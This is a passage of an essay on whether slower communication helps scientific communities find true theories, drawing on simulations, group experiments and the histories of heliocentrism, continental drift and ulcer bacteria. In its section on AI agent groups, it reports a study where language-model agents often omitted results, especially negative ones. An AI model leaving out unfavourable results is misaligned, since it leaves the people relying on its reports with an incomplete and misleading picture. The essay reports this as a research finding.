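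Larger groups also benefited less from limited communication. With 100 agents and the original tiny gap, the fully connected network found the better method in 99.12% of runs and the ring in all of them. However, the connected network took an average of 20 rounds to settle, while the ring took 1,977. If a round lasted a month, the connected community would take under two years and the ring about 165.

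That is a lot to give up for less than one percentage point of reliability. The benefit of choosing correctly is also small, since the better drug in this setting cures one extra patient in a thousand. A defender of the model could fairly reply that two theories may differ enormously even when their success rates in current experiments are nearly the same. Rosenstock and colleagues also never saw Zollman's ranking of the networks reverse in this kind of model, so it may hold everywhere, even where the differences are too small to detect.

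Their practical objection is harder to answer. The ring helps only where good data are scarce, and it is odd to advise scientists to share less data when they already have so little. A field could instead demand more data before it drops a theory, or encourage some of its members to keep testing the less popular one. Either approach would keep the less popular theory under consideration while still letting everyone see all the results.

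Zollman's later work supports part of this. He and Erich Kummerfeld gave eight agents a different rule, under which they usually chose the method with the best record so far but sometimes tried the other one. The ring did better when such experiments were rare, and the fully connected network did better when they were frequent. Rosenstock and colleagues found that both differences faded as the better method became easier to recognise.

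Frey and Šešelja (2018), in *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, changed Zollman's assumptions about what makes a theory successful, how scientists interact and how they choose what to work on. They concluded that the effect of connectedness depends heavily on context. According to Šešelja, the ring network lost its advantage even on hard problems if the agents were cautious about abandoning their current theory. Letting the agents criticise one another did not remove the advantage unless they were also cautious.

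Šešelja also describes a model made of arguments instead of slot machines, in which a study that supports one theory can undermine a study that supports its rival. Better-connected groups performed better under various conditions. Their agents learned about problems with the theory they weren't working on, while isolated agents could go on trusting a study because they had never heard the objection to it. This model seems closer to the ether dispute, in which Lorentz corrected Michelson's calculation and poor communication would only have delayed the correction.

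### Searching a landscape

Scientists in a bandit model choose between two methods, but a real research project combines many choices, and one choice can make another work less well. Social scientists represent these interactions with the NK landscape, a model borrowed from theoretical biology. N is the number of yes-or-no choices, and K is the number of other choices that affect how well each one works.

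Suppose a laboratory must choose a sample preparation, a dye and a microscope, and each comes in an old and a new version. The preparation has to suit the dye, the dye has to suit the microscope, and the microscope has to suit the preparation, so N is 3 and K is 1. Each pair scores 0.6 if both items are old, 0.9 if both are new, and 0.2 if one is old and the other new. The laboratory's score is the average of its three pair scores.

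| New items | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 |
| One | 0.33 |
| Two | 0.43 |
| All three | 0.90 |

If a laboratory with only old equipment replaces one item, its score falls to 0.33, so it changes back. It is on a local peak, where every small change lowers the score even though a much better combination exists. To reach 0.90, it must either accept lower scores for a while or copy a laboratory that started with a different combination. If K were 0, each item's contribution would not depend on the other items, and the laboratory could improve one item at a time. Researchers usually assign the contributions at random and use more choices. With N at 20, there are more than a million combinations.

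David Lazer and Allan Friedman put a network of agents on such landscapes in 2007. Each agent copied the best solution among its neighbours if it was better than its own. Otherwise, the agent changed one of its own choices and kept the change if it helped. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (Smaldino, Pérez Velilla, Werling and colleagues, 2024) recounts that dense networks did best on simple problems and sparse ones on complex problems. Well-connected agents improved quickly at first by copying the same early success, but this left them all on or near the same peak. Sparse networks took longer to agree and ended with better solutions.

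So far this resembles Zollman's result, but the agents err for a different reason. Zollman's doctors see misleading data, while the group on the landscape sees accurate scores but settles too early because it has not searched far enough. More careful replication would help the doctors but not the landscape group, whose members already know exactly how good their solution is.

A community could keep exploring without communicating less if each agent copied a randomly chosen neighbour with a better solution, instead of always copying the neighbour with the best one. In simulations with 100 agents and N set to 20, communities that followed the "best" rule scored higher at first, but those that followed the "better" rule usually finished with higher scores. Adding connections considerably lowered the final scores of the "best" communities but hardly affected those of the "better" ones. The "better"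 rule preserved rival solutions without requiring any agent to accept a worse solution than it already had.

The rule has two weaknesses. It works less reliably if agents copy each other in every round, because they move on before exploring the area around each solution. Some may find a decent peak and draw everyone to it while others are one step short of a better one. Agents can also gain by breaking the rule. In a mixed community, those that copied the best did well early and later benefited from what the rule-following agents had found. A young scientist who needs results before a grant runs out has a similar reason to copy the best.

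### What kind of delay helps

Smaldino and colleagues argue that results like these follow a single principle, that anything that keeps a group's solutions varied for longer will improve the one it finally agrees on. They reached this conclusion by comparing six families of models, including bandits, landscapes and models of how firms learn. In one of the models of firms, firms did better when new employees adopted the company's beliefs more slowly.

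A helpful delay can have unflattering causes, such as moderate distrust between two groups or a preference for one's own ideas. Smaldino and colleagues also cite simulations from Boroomand and Smaldino's *Superiority Bias and Communication Noise Can Enhance Collective Problem Solving* in which copying errors improved the final solution, even when agents missed as much as half of what they tried to copy, because no two agents ended up with quite the same solution.

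Another successful rule looks more like good scientific practice. Agents looked at a few neighbours and copied a solution only if most of them had already adopted it. Otherwise, they searched on their own. Several agents had therefore vetted a solution before it spread.

On simple problems, however, delay is purely a disadvantage. The effects of different causes of delay don't simply add together, as the stubborn ring showed, and strong distrust can split a community permanently. The models also assume that everyone wants the same thing and agrees on which solution is better. When some agents try to push the group towards a conclusion that suits them, connected communities do better because their honest members have more evidence to set against the pressure.

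These models also assume that agents are never idle, which matters a great deal for the defence of slow science. In the ring that took 1,977 rounds, each agent ran 1,000 trials per round. The simulations therefore give no support to the idea that science benefits when a manuscript waits for a referee or a textbook waits for its next edition.

This narrows the list of mechanisms that anyone could sensibly use in real science. Cutting conferences or slowing journals would withhold useful data from everyone, and the benefit would depend on knowing in advance that the problem was hard in the right way. Encouraging distrust or bias would be unethical and risky. Briefly isolating teams is more promising. Four teams working on the Event Horizon Telescope's image of a black hole used different methods and did not compare pictures until each had finished. This kept their tests of one question independent,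 which is related to keeping rival theories alive but not the same.

Funders probably have the best tools for keeping research diverse. They can spend most of their money on the leading approach and reserve a smaller share for its rivals, with grants long enough to keep an unpopular laboratory open. When reviewers disagree about which approach is promising, funders can choose among the sound proposals by lottery. The scientists who take the unpopular grants bear most of the career risk, so it seems fair to pay them for it. Medicine has a stricter limit, because doctors can't ethically give patients a treatment that the evidence shows to be worse just for the sake of diversity in research.

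### A better idea in the minority

Most of these models start before the agents have agreed on anything. *Challenging the Consensus* (Heydari Fard, 2025) starts with a field that has already settled on a poor answer. It places forty agents, each with four neighbours, on an NK landscape with N = 10 and K = 5. At the start, 80% of the agents share a solution that scores 0.290, and the other 20% share one that scores 0.619.

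The agents also tend to conform. Half of a solution's appeal to an agent comes from its true score, and half from the share of the agent's neighbours who belong to the same group and hold the same solution. A dissenter surrounded by the majority rates the better solution at 0.31, half its true score of 0.619. A neighbour in the majority, with three like-minded neighbours out of four, rates the worse one at 0.52, so the dissenter adopts it. An isolated agent would rate even a perfect solution, with a score of 1, at only 0.50, and that solution would also lose.

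When Heydari Fard scattered a minority with the better solution through the network, everyone adopted that solution in only 25% of runs. When the minority's members were neighbours, everyone adopted it in 88% of runs. An agent at the edge of such a cluster, with two allies and two opponents, rates the better solution at 0.56, enough to beat 0.52, so the solution spreads outwards. Clustering did not help a minority with a worse solution, since the population almost always settled on the majority's better one.

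In this model, conformity is a poor filter because it keeps out three-quarters of the good minority ideas along with the bad ones. Clustered populations reject bad ideas almost as reliably and lose far fewer good ones. They also take longer to agree, so the delay is selective, but it comes from grouping dissenters together rather than from making them wait.

The selectivity depends on the generous assumption that agents see the true scores of their neighbours' solutions, and that conformity only distorts how much weight they give those scores. A real field often can't tell whether a small school with its own journal and conferences has the solution that scores 0.619 or the one that scores 0.290. Clustering also made almost no difference when the majority was still exploring, so the same advice may not suit both open and settled questions.

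### What a simulation can establish

After nearly two decades of this work, researchers still disagree about whether networks that slow information down work better than networks that spread it efficiently (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025, *Copy or collaborate?*). They disagree partly because their models describe different problems. A small group with noisy data, a large group with clear data and a group stuck on a local peak need different networks.

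Šešelja distinguishes simulations of what is merely logically possible from simulations of what could happen in the real world. A simple model usually starts as the first kind. To become the second, it needs tests of whether its result survives changes in the assumptions, and evidence that the remaining conditions occur in actual research. A modeller might, for example, take the size and shape of the network from citation records. *What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, also by Frey and Šešelja, goes further and calls it unwarranted to treat existing simulations as informative about actual science.

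Zollman and Conor Mayo-Wilson have replied that a model need not pass such tests if its purpose is to show that something is possible, and that plausible assumptions and a simplified historical case can be enough. This is a good defence of the bandit model as an argument against the claim that more communication always helps science, because one plausible counterexample refutes that claim.

These models are a weak basis for a claim about history. To estimate how often slow communication has saved a good theory, someone would need to know how many fields have had few members, small samples and rival theories that were hard to tell apart, and how many of those fields had no other source of caution. Rosenstock and colleagues concede that nobody has a good sense of which real communities the models represent.

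## Experiments with groups solving problems

Real people may not copy each other the way simulated scientists are programmed to, so several researchers have put people into similar networks and given them hard problems. Most of these experiments test Lazer and Friedman's prediction that groups find better solutions to complex problems when information spreads slowly.

### Breaks in contact

Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, gave groups of three the travelling salesperson problem. Each player looked for the shortest round trip through 25 cities on a map. Small improvements often lead to a dead end, because a player can't change one leg of a route without changing at least one other. The groups had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds for each map. Some players saw their partners' latest routes every round, some saw them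 only every third round, and some never saw them.

| Contact with partners | Groups that found the shortest route | Same, when players could reload their best route | Different routes tried (without reloading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 33.3% | 39.1% | 21.4 |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 39.3% | 27.5 |
| None | 44.1% | 38.1% | 30.5 |

Players in constant contact copied decent routes and tried fewer new ones. Isolated players tried the most new routes, but the weaker players had nobody to learn from, so the average route was longer. Groups with breaks matched the isolated groups' best routes and the constantly connected groups' average. The difference between 48.3% with breaks and 44.1% in isolation could easily be chance, so breaks did not clearly beat isolation at finding the best route, but they did lead to a shorter average route.

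Even the leading players benefited from contact after a break, although their partners' routes were worse than their own. A worse route can still contain a good stretch that the best one lacks. Players in constant contact came within a few legs of the shortest route in 18.5% of rounds, compared with 10.6% for players who had breaks. But once they were that close, they improved their route only 2.9% of the time, compared with 8.9% for players who had breaks. By then their partners' routes had become too similar to help much.

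The results in the third column of the table make these findings harder to apply to science. In some trials, players could reload their own best earlier route with one click. They explored less, their average routes improved, and all three kinds of group found the shortest route about equally often, so the breaks made almost no difference on that measure. These trials are arguably the closer analogy to science, because scientists can always return to an old theory or reread an old paper.

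### Combining separate discoveries

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) asked 144 students in Montpellier to develop a remedy for an imaginary virus. Players mixed three ingredients at a time, starting with six, and learned how well each mixture worked. Two of the 56 possible starting mixtures also yielded a new ingredient, one opening path A and the other path B. Each path led to further ingredients and higher scores. To advance past the third ingredient on either path, players had to combine it with the third ingredient from the other.

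In 12 groups of six, everyone saw everyone else's mixtures throughout the 72 trials. In another 12 groups, players worked in isolated pairs for 36 trials. Individuals then visited other pairs for three trials at a time.

The fully connected groups scored higher at first. But in almost 70% of cases, players adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery, so the whole group tended to follow one path. These groups made their best remedy after only 35 trials on average, and none found the third ingredient of both paths. Seven of the 12 partly connected groups did, and all seven then combined them. If the arrangement made no difference, all seven successes would fall in the same condition only about once in 220 times.

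Five of the partly connected groups failed despite the separation between pairs. In three of them, all three pairs happened to choose the same path, so visitors had nothing new to share. In the other two, pairs began on different paths, but after a visit the weaker pairs switched to the more rewarding one.

Derex and Boyd designed the game so that progress eventually required two lines of work. Some science is like this, such as Planck's theory of radiation, which joined his work on heat to Boltzmann's statistics. The game shows why a community might want to keep both lines going, but not how often real problems have this structure.

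### A competition for data scientists

The experiment in *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) is probably the closest of these to actual research. In it, 180 people trained in statistics built predictive models. In one trial, participants predicted a large company's weekly sales from 14 possible variables, which allow 16,384 combinations.

Each of the eight trials compared two groups that had the same data and the same starting models. Members of the fully connected group saw the four best models in the whole group, while members of the ring saw only the models of their four neighbours. After 15 rounds, the ring's best model was better than the fully connected group's in all eight trials, by 20% on average. The ring found the best possible model in four trials, and the fully connected group never found it.

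The fully connected groups had been well ahead after the first round, when 64% of their members copied the best available model. Members of the ring groups explored from more varied starting points, so they found 36% more distinct models without spending more of their turns exploring.

The rules of the competition probably contributed to this result. Participants could add or remove only one variable at a time, and the software reversed any change that made the model worse, so nobody could accept a temporarily worse model to reach a better one. Brackbill and Centola chose these rules to match Lazer and Friedman's assumptions, and argued that they suit fields where people must show continual improvement. They also ran simulations in which agents sometimes made random moves, and the ring kept its advantage. But statisticians outside the competition can try a completely different model, and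 it's unclear how much of the ring's advantage would remain if real participants could do the same.

### When better-connected groups win

Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, got the opposite result. Groups of 16 searched for the most valuable spot on a hidden landscape that had one highest peak and several lower ones. They played 15 rounds. In all eight networks, each player saw the choices and payoffs of three others, but the average number of steps between two players ranged from 2.20 to 3.87. Groups with shorter average distances earned more.

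The evidence is weakened by the fact that the games used only eight networks. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) reanalysed 232 games from the experiment and found that each extra step of distance cost players about 4.65 points per move. If distance made no difference, a slope this steep would arise about 1% of the time when every game is counted as separate evidence, but about 8% of the time when each network is counted once, using its average.

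Even if the result is real, it may not conflict with the others. Derex and Boyd point out that players on the map could jump anywhere. Someone stuck on a low peak could try a distant spot and lose only one move, whereas players in the remedy game could not reach the best mixtures until they had made earlier discoveries.

People also copied less readily on the map. According to He and colleagues, 54% of moves landed close to a neighbour's previous choice, and the players were still about 10 squares apart on average in the last round, down from 43 in the first. Mason and Watts thought this partial, imprecise copying kept the group varied enough for fast communication to help.

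Two simulation studies support this explanation. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) found that slow networks did better when agents copied their most successful contact, and fast ones did better when agents copied the most common solution. Akçakır and colleagues let agents either copy a neighbour's solution or ask the neighbour, who had different skills, what it would try next from the agent's position. Slow networks did better when agents mostly copied, and fast ones did better when agents mostly asked for advice. On complex problems, the best solutions found by fully connected agents who only copied were worse than those found by agents working alone, much like the results for players in constant contact in the travelling salesperson experiment.

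The scoring method can also affect whether a fast network does better than a slow one. Mason and Watts counted points from every round, which could favor a fast network because a group gained by finding a good spot early. Brackbill and Centola compared the models that groups had at the end, so the same network could do worse by their measure.

The two experiments also compared different ranges of speed. In a ring of ten people with four neighbours each, the average distance is 1.67 steps. Most of Brackbill and Centola's "slow" groups were therefore more tightly connected than the fastest groups in the map experiment. The comparison is rough because group sizes differed, but both results could be right if groups do best somewhere between full connection and near isolation.

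Problem difficulty probably changes where that middle lies. *Learning along with others* (2013) reports that, in experiments and simulations, the best network for solving a problem varied systematically with the problem's difficulty. In the simulations in *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution*, the best network under some conditions was the worst under others, and chance mattered as much as the network.

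### Groups of AI agents

He and colleagues also had 16 copies of one of OpenAI's open-weight models play the map game on the same eight networks. In 7,677 of 7,680 opening moves, the agents chose the exact centre of the map, so each group initially learned little more than a single agent would have. When the agents were instructed to start at random, their average payoff rose by 9.4 points, more than three times the gap between the best and worst networks. Shorter distances significantly helped the agents only after this change.

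Even then, the agents copied in 86% of moves and ended up two or three squares apart. Their copying was also less selective. People who copied more tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.69), but the link was weaker for the AI agents (0.42 with random starts and 0.25 without). He and colleagues tested one model with one basic prompt, so other models may behave differently. The result still shows that many AI agents can amount to very few independent attempts.

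In other AI experiments, looser connections have helped. *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (Nisioti, Risi and colleagues, 2024) used Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements to make new ones. Groups with changing connections beat fully connected groups, as in the remedy game. A review, *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), concludes that a few well-placed long-range links help AI groups explore more than uniformly dense connections do. It adds that imperfect copying preserves exploration but can distort information.

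*Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied something closer to the removal of false theories. In one task, 40 AI agents had to work out which four of 16 possible terms made up an equation of motion. Each agent held several partial hypotheses and could test one per round. Each surviving hypothesis branched into two more detailed versions. A test that ruled out one term ruled out every hypothesis containing it, including other agents' hypotheses if those agents heard the result.

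Wrong hypotheses therefore multiply unless agents share enough refutations. Suppose each neighbour's report eliminates a tenth of an agent's wrong hypotheses. With *d* neighbours, each round multiplies the number of wrong hypotheses by about 2 × 0.9^*d*. This factor is 1.06 with six neighbours, so wrong hypotheses increase, but 0.96 with seven, so they eventually die out.

For the physics task, the theory predicted that this threshold would be about six neighbours. Agents running GPT-6 Luna needed about eight. Agents running Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, also needed about eight when the software passed on every result automatically, but they needed 17 when they chose what to report. Agents often left out results, especially the negative ones that would have eliminated wrong hypotheses, which is also a problem in fields that publish only their successes.

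Giving GPT-6 Luna more time to reason generally raised the threshold or left it unchanged. Each agent became at least as likely to finish the task, but the agents converged on the same informative tests, and the number of different components they tested fell from 14.2 to 8.8.

### From the laboratory to a scientific field

The finding most likely to apply to science is that people who see a decent answer early often stop looking elsewhere. Data scientists did this with real statistical problems, and there is little reason to think that professors would act differently. Leading players also benefited from seeing worse routes. Something similar could plausibly happen in science, since a theory that is wrong overall may contain a piece that a rival theory is missing.

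The incentives in these experiments are less like those in science. Brackbill and Centola's participants could earn at most $10, and nobody in these experiments had a reputation or a laboratory to protect. A scientist who has worked on a theory for twenty years may hold on to it much longer than a player sticks to a route. Career pressures can also have the opposite effect, as with the young scientist who copies the best approach before a grant runs out. Mason (2011) described a game with the same conflict, in which players gained individually by using solutions others had found, while the group gained if they looked for new ones.

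The largest difference is that the players learned the true score of every attempt, usually within seconds. A group could settle for a mediocre route but could not mistake a long route for a short one. The human experiments can therefore test whether slower communication prevents premature convergence, but not whether it prevents false acceptance, because the players never received a misleading result. In the physics task, wrong hypotheses survived for a while, but every test gave the right answer, and more communication removed the errors faster.

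A better test of whether slowness corrects errors would give players some misleading scores and let them spend a turn checking a partner's result. The experimenter could then vary how quickly results spread and count the false results the group adopted and the true ones it dropped. These counts would show whether delay kept out false results more than true ones.

The experiments also suggest that groups can benefit from working apart even briefly. Players in the travelling salesperson experiment worked apart for two rounds at a time, or less than two minutes, and the pairs in the remedy game did so for 36 trials, or less than half an hour. The benefit seems to have come from the number of independent attempts they made before comparing results.

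## True ideas that were resisted

Unlike the players in the network experiments, astronomers, geologists and doctors have often had to work with misleading results. Heliocentrism, continental drift and the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers met decades of resistance and turned out to be right. Historians remember these cases for that reason, so they can't be used to estimate how often resistance stops a false idea. But they help us examine how good the objections were, what evidence changed people's minds, whether the delay produced that evidence, and what harm the delay did.

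### Stars too big to believe

Copernicus proposed in 1543 that Earth circles the Sun. If it does, the stars should appear to shift slightly over the year as Earth moves from one side of its orbit to the other. Nobody could see this shift, called annual parallax. Copernicus replied that the stars were too far away for the shift to be visible.

He was right, but his answer created a second problem, which Graney (2011) reconstructs from Brahe's figures in *Regarding how Tycho Brahe noted the absurdity of the Copernican Theory*. Brahe, the leading observer of his time, could fix a star's position to within about a minute of arc, a thirtieth of the Moon's apparent width. He also measured the apparent width of bright stars as about two minutes.

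| | Earth stands still, stars just beyond Saturn | Earth moves, stars far enough away to hide parallax |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the stars (Earth–Sun distance = 1) | 12.5 | Almost 7,000 |
| True width of a bright star (Sun = 1) | 0.8 | About 450 |

The bottom row comes from a simple proportion. A bright star seemed to be about a fifteenth as wide as the Sun, so at 7,000 times the distance it had to be about 450 times as wide as the Sun. Christoph Rothmann, a German Copernican, asked what was so absurd about a star as large as Earth's orbit, since a great king deserves a great palace. Brahe was understandably not persuaded. In his system, the planets circled the Sun while the Sun circled a stationary Earth, which gave the same planetary motions without requiring giant stars.

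The first telescopes strengthened the objection. They showed stars as definite disks, which we now know to be an effect of diffraction, and still showed no parallax. In 1651 the Jesuit astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli weighed 126 arguments for and against Copernicus. According to *Of Mites and Men* (2018), he found only two decisive, both against a moving Earth. One was star size. The other was that nobody could detect the sideways deflection that Earth's rotation gives to moving objects, now called the Coriolis effect.

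So these were good objections, and the Copernicans couldn't say what was wrong with the measurements behind them. The English astronomer Jeremiah Horrocks found the error by watching the Moon pass in front of the Pleiades. A star as wide as Brahe's figure would take nearly four minutes to disappear behind the Moon's edge, but each star vanished instantly. By the early eighteenth century Edmund Halley could call the stars' apparent size an "Optick Fallacy". Horrocks died in 1641, ten years before Riccioli's book appeared, but his observation was published only after it. Some of the delay in reaching consensus was therefore publication lag, which kept a crucial fact from Riccioli, who was weighing the arguments most carefully.

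Friedrich Bessel measured a star's parallax in 1838. By then astronomers had believed in a moving Earth for well over a century, largely because Kepler's elliptical orbits predicted the planets' positions so well and Newton's theory of gravity explained the ellipses. It was reasonable not to wait for Bessel's measurement, because once astronomers could regard the stars as mere points of light, great distance no longer implied absurd size, and the missing parallax was only weak evidence against a moving Earth.

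Of the three cases, the resistance to Copernicus probably best supports delay. Copernicus had built his orbits out of circles, and Kepler replaced them with ellipses using observations by Brahe, the theory's ablest opponent. Astronomers who accepted the theory in 1560 would have had the right arrangement of the planets, but the wrong orbits and no physics to explain them. The delay also seems to have done little harm, because anyone who used Brahe's system could predict the sky equally well. However, some of the resistance, such as the Catholic Church's decision in 1616 to suspend Copernicus's book, did nothing to test the theory.

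The delay was also longer than Oreskes suggests with "more than 50 years" in Scientific American. Graney counts perhaps fifteen identifiable Copernicans in the time of Brahe, who died 58 years after Copernicus's book appeared.

### Drifting continents

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had moved apart. Oreskes's *Continental Drift* describes how the old explanation of Earth's surface was already failing. Geologists had thought that the planet was cooling and shrinking, and that its crust wrinkled like the skin of a drying apple. But the folded rocks of the Alps implied far more shrinking than was possible, and radioactivity turned out to heat the interior. Matching fossils in Africa, India and South America suggested that these lands had once been connected, but a continent between them could not have sunk to become ocean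 floor, because gravity measurements showed that continents float on denser material. Wegener's theory fit both the fossils and the gravity measurements.

Many geologists hated the idea of continental drift. William Scott of Princeton called it "Utter damned rot" in 1923, according to Mountain Mystery's *100 Years of Drift* (2016). The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys thought the crust was far too rigid for continents to move, and he still thought so when he died in 1989. But one man's refusal to change his mind is poor evidence about older geologists in general.

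According to Oreskes, the usual explanation for why geologists rejected continental drift, that Wegener had no mechanism, is false. Geologists debated several mechanisms in the 1920s and 1930s. Arthur Holmes, a British geologist, argued that radioactive heat drives slow currents in the mantle, the layer beneath the crust, and that these currents carry the continents along. He also answered the objection about rigidity by pointing out that rock can be rigid during the sudden shock of an earthquake and still flow under pressure that lasts for ages. Geologists already knew that Scandinavia was rising slowly after losing the weight of its ice sheets, so the material beneath it had to be able to flow.

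Oreskes's argument is convincing, though perhaps not enough to make the usual explanation entirely false. Nobody in 1930 could check whether the mantle moved as Holmes said. Pellegrini (2019) quotes a more careful version of the usual explanation, in which geologists lacked a *convincing* mechanism and struggled to test the theory with the techniques they had. Later events favour Oreskes, though. When the American geologist Harry Hess revived drift around 1960, he used essentially Holmes's mechanism. If the lack of a convincing mechanism had been the main obstacle, Holmes's should not have been good enough thirty years later.

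Oreskes instead traces the American hostility to commitments that American geologists already held. They believed in weighing several hypotheses against one another, and Wegener seemed to have started from his conclusion. They also used living animals and climates to interpret fossils, and drift threatened this method because a continent that had moved might carry animals that didn't match its latitude.

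Geologists' best objection to continental drift concerned gravity. Two American geodesists, John Hayford and William Bowie, had predicted gravity across the United States very accurately by assuming that mountains stand high because the rock below them is less dense. Drift conflicted with this successful model because it implied that collisions had squeezed and thickened the crust under mountains. But geologists had at first taken the model's success only as proof that mountains float, and later came to treat it as proof of Hayford and Bowie's account of how they float.

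In 1933 Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis offered another explanation for the fossils, proposing that narrow land bridges had once joined the continents and later sunk. The only evidence for these bridges was the fossils they were meant to explain, but the idea won wide acceptance in North America. This counts against seeing the American reaction to Wegener as healthy caution. Geologists who thought he had claimed more than his evidence supported resisted his true theory, yet accepted a false one with much less evidence.

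*The Rejection of Continental Drift* (Oreskes, 1999) contrasts united American opposition to drift with a more receptive Europe. That seems broadly right but too simple. German opinion ranged from violent rejection to active acceptance, and the French were sceptical, according to *The Reaction in Continental Europe to Wegener's Theory of Continental Drift* (2007). NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)* calls the whole international reaction "militantly hostile". Historians also disagree about the American reaction. Many give a leading role to a 1926 symposium of petroleum geologists, but *American Intransigence* (2007) denies that it turned Americans against drift or that its papers justified rejecting the theory.

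Even modest differences between countries may have helped the idea of continental drift survive. Holmes worked in Britain, and the South African geologist Alexander du Toit published a full geological case for drift in 1937, with little effect in North America. The idea kept supporters in some places when it had almost none in others, somewhat like the clustered minorities in Heydari Fard's simulations.

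### How the seafloor settled it

Some rocks preserve the direction of Earth's magnetic field at the time they formed. In the 1950s two British groups, led by Patrick Blackett and Keith Runcorn, found that old rocks had moved relative to the magnetic poles. Either the poles or the continents had shifted, and comparisons with rocks from India and Australia suggested that the continents had moved.

Hess then suggested that new seafloor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards. Geophysicists also knew that Earth's magnetic field had reversed many times. Lawrence Morley in Canada, and independently Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews in Britain, combined the two ideas. They predicted that new rock would record the direction of the field as it formed, so the seafloor should carry matching magnetic stripes on both sides of a ridge. If the field reversed 900,000 years ago and each side moves away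 at four centimetres a year, there should be a boundary about 36 kilometres from the ridge in both directions. There was no reason to expect this symmetry if the seafloor stood still, so the prediction could easily have failed.

The early data were not good enough to settle whether the seafloor was spreading. Vine (1966) recalled that one fundamental difficulty had persisted because nobody thought a large, detailed survey of a ridge crest was available, although the US Naval Oceanographic Office had surveyed one south-west of Iceland in 1963. The research ship *Eltanin* then crossed a ridge in the South Pacific on its nineteenth voyage and recorded a magnetic profile with clear symmetry out to nearly 500 kilometres from the ridge, compared with about 100 in earlier work, according to Alberto Malinverno. In 1966 researchers also identified a magnetic reversal about 900,000 years old in rocks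 on land, and according to PBS's *A Science Odyssey*, the revised sequence of reversals matched the seafloor pattern perfectly. By 1968 geophysicists had a working theory of plate tectonics.

The decades of rejection did very little to produce this evidence. The US Navy paid for seafloor research for military reasons, and Blackett and Runcorn had set out to study the magnetic field. Geologists could not have done the decisive test in 1930 even if they had all favored Wegener's theory, because they lacked the ships, the magnetometers and the dates. The sensible verdict then was "possible, not proved". Most American geologists rejected the theory more firmly than that, and a young geologist among them would have had little reason to look for a test.

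The theory of continental drift did improve before geologists accepted it. Wegener's continents moved through the material beneath them, whereas in plate tectonics the continents and the ocean floor move together on plates up to 100 kilometres thick. But almost none of that improvement happened in the two decades after 1933. It took roughly ten years, once magnetic data began to arrive. The harm from the earlier delay is hard to measure. Geologists lost time on land bridges that had never existed, but the delay doesn't seem to have caused any deaths.

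### The bacterium in the stomach

Researchers saw bacteria in stomach ulcers as early as 1875 and suggested that they caused the ulcers, at about the time others began to blame stomach acid. According to the usual story, both theories had support until 1954, when the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined stomach tissue from 1,180 people and found no bacteria. He concluded that earlier sightings had been contamination, but he had used a stain that shows the bacterium poorly.

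In this version, which Zollman used to illustrate his model, doctors rejected a true idea because they accepted one negative study too quickly. A slower field might have asked for a second test with a different stain. That test would have been easy to think of, because A. Stone Freedberg and Louis Barron had stressed the need for a silver stain in a 1940 paper that Palmer cited.

The story that Palmer killed the bacterial theory of ulcers is probably wrong, because hardly anybody was working on that theory. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers, published from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one discussed the idea in any detail, while 145 contained the string "acid". The search missed work in other languages, and they lacked the data to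 count how often others cited Palmer, so he may still have discouraged the few who remained interested.

Doctors had some decent reasons to drop the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Early in the twentieth century, Fenton Turck blamed one common bacterium, but others could not reproduce his findings. Edward Rosenow blamed streptococci that spread from the teeth and tonsils, and advised surgeons to remove the sources. Others could not replicate his results, and many people with infected teeth were healthy. Reducing stomach acid, however, helped patients. In 1943 Lester Dragstedt and a colleague introduced an operation that cut the nerve that stimulates acid secretion, and this operation remained the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s.

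These reasons were weaker than they looked. The failed replications counted against only two particular bacteria. The success of acid treatment hardly helped distinguish the theories, because reducing acid would help a damaged stomach whether acid or an infection had started the damage. By the 1950s many doctors also blamed stress and an "ulcer type" of personality. They had adopted wrong theories that came with useful treatments and had largely stopped testing the right one, so their mistake was not slowness to accept a theory.

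This partly resembles Zollman's simulated doctors, who stop getting evidence about a drug once they abandon it. But Radomski and colleagues conclude that the ulcer case does not show that fast communication did harm. They add that historical examples of such harm may be hard to find, because a misleading result that spreads widely also reaches more people who might notice its flaws.

From 1958 the Greek doctor John Lykoudis treated ulcer patients with antibiotics, apparently with great success. He could not get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him. Ulcers often heal for a while without treatment, so colleagues were entitled to ask for a controlled trial to test whether the antibiotics worked. Fining him gave them no evidence either way.

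By 1978 gastroenterologists were reporting that acid treatment controlled ulcers without curing them, since symptoms returned when patients stopped taking it. The next year Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, saw spiral bacteria in stomach tissue using a silver stain. When he and Barry Marshall reported the finding, many doctors disbelieved it because of Palmer's conclusions, so Palmer's study may have done more harm in the 1980s than in the 1950s. Marshall then drank a culture of the bacterium, fell ill and recovered with antibiotics. This showed that the bacterium could infect a healthy stomach, but not that it caused ulcers. Trials gave better evidence, because ulcers rarely returned in patients cleared of the infection. In 1994 an expert panel at the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics.

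Hook (2021), in *Scientific Dissent*, argues that doctors could reasonably doubt Warren and Marshall until later work supported them. That seems fair for the roughly ten years when researchers were repeating the observations and running trials. It doesn't excuse the 25 years between Palmer and Warren, when the silver stain was available but hardly anyone used it to look for the bacteria.

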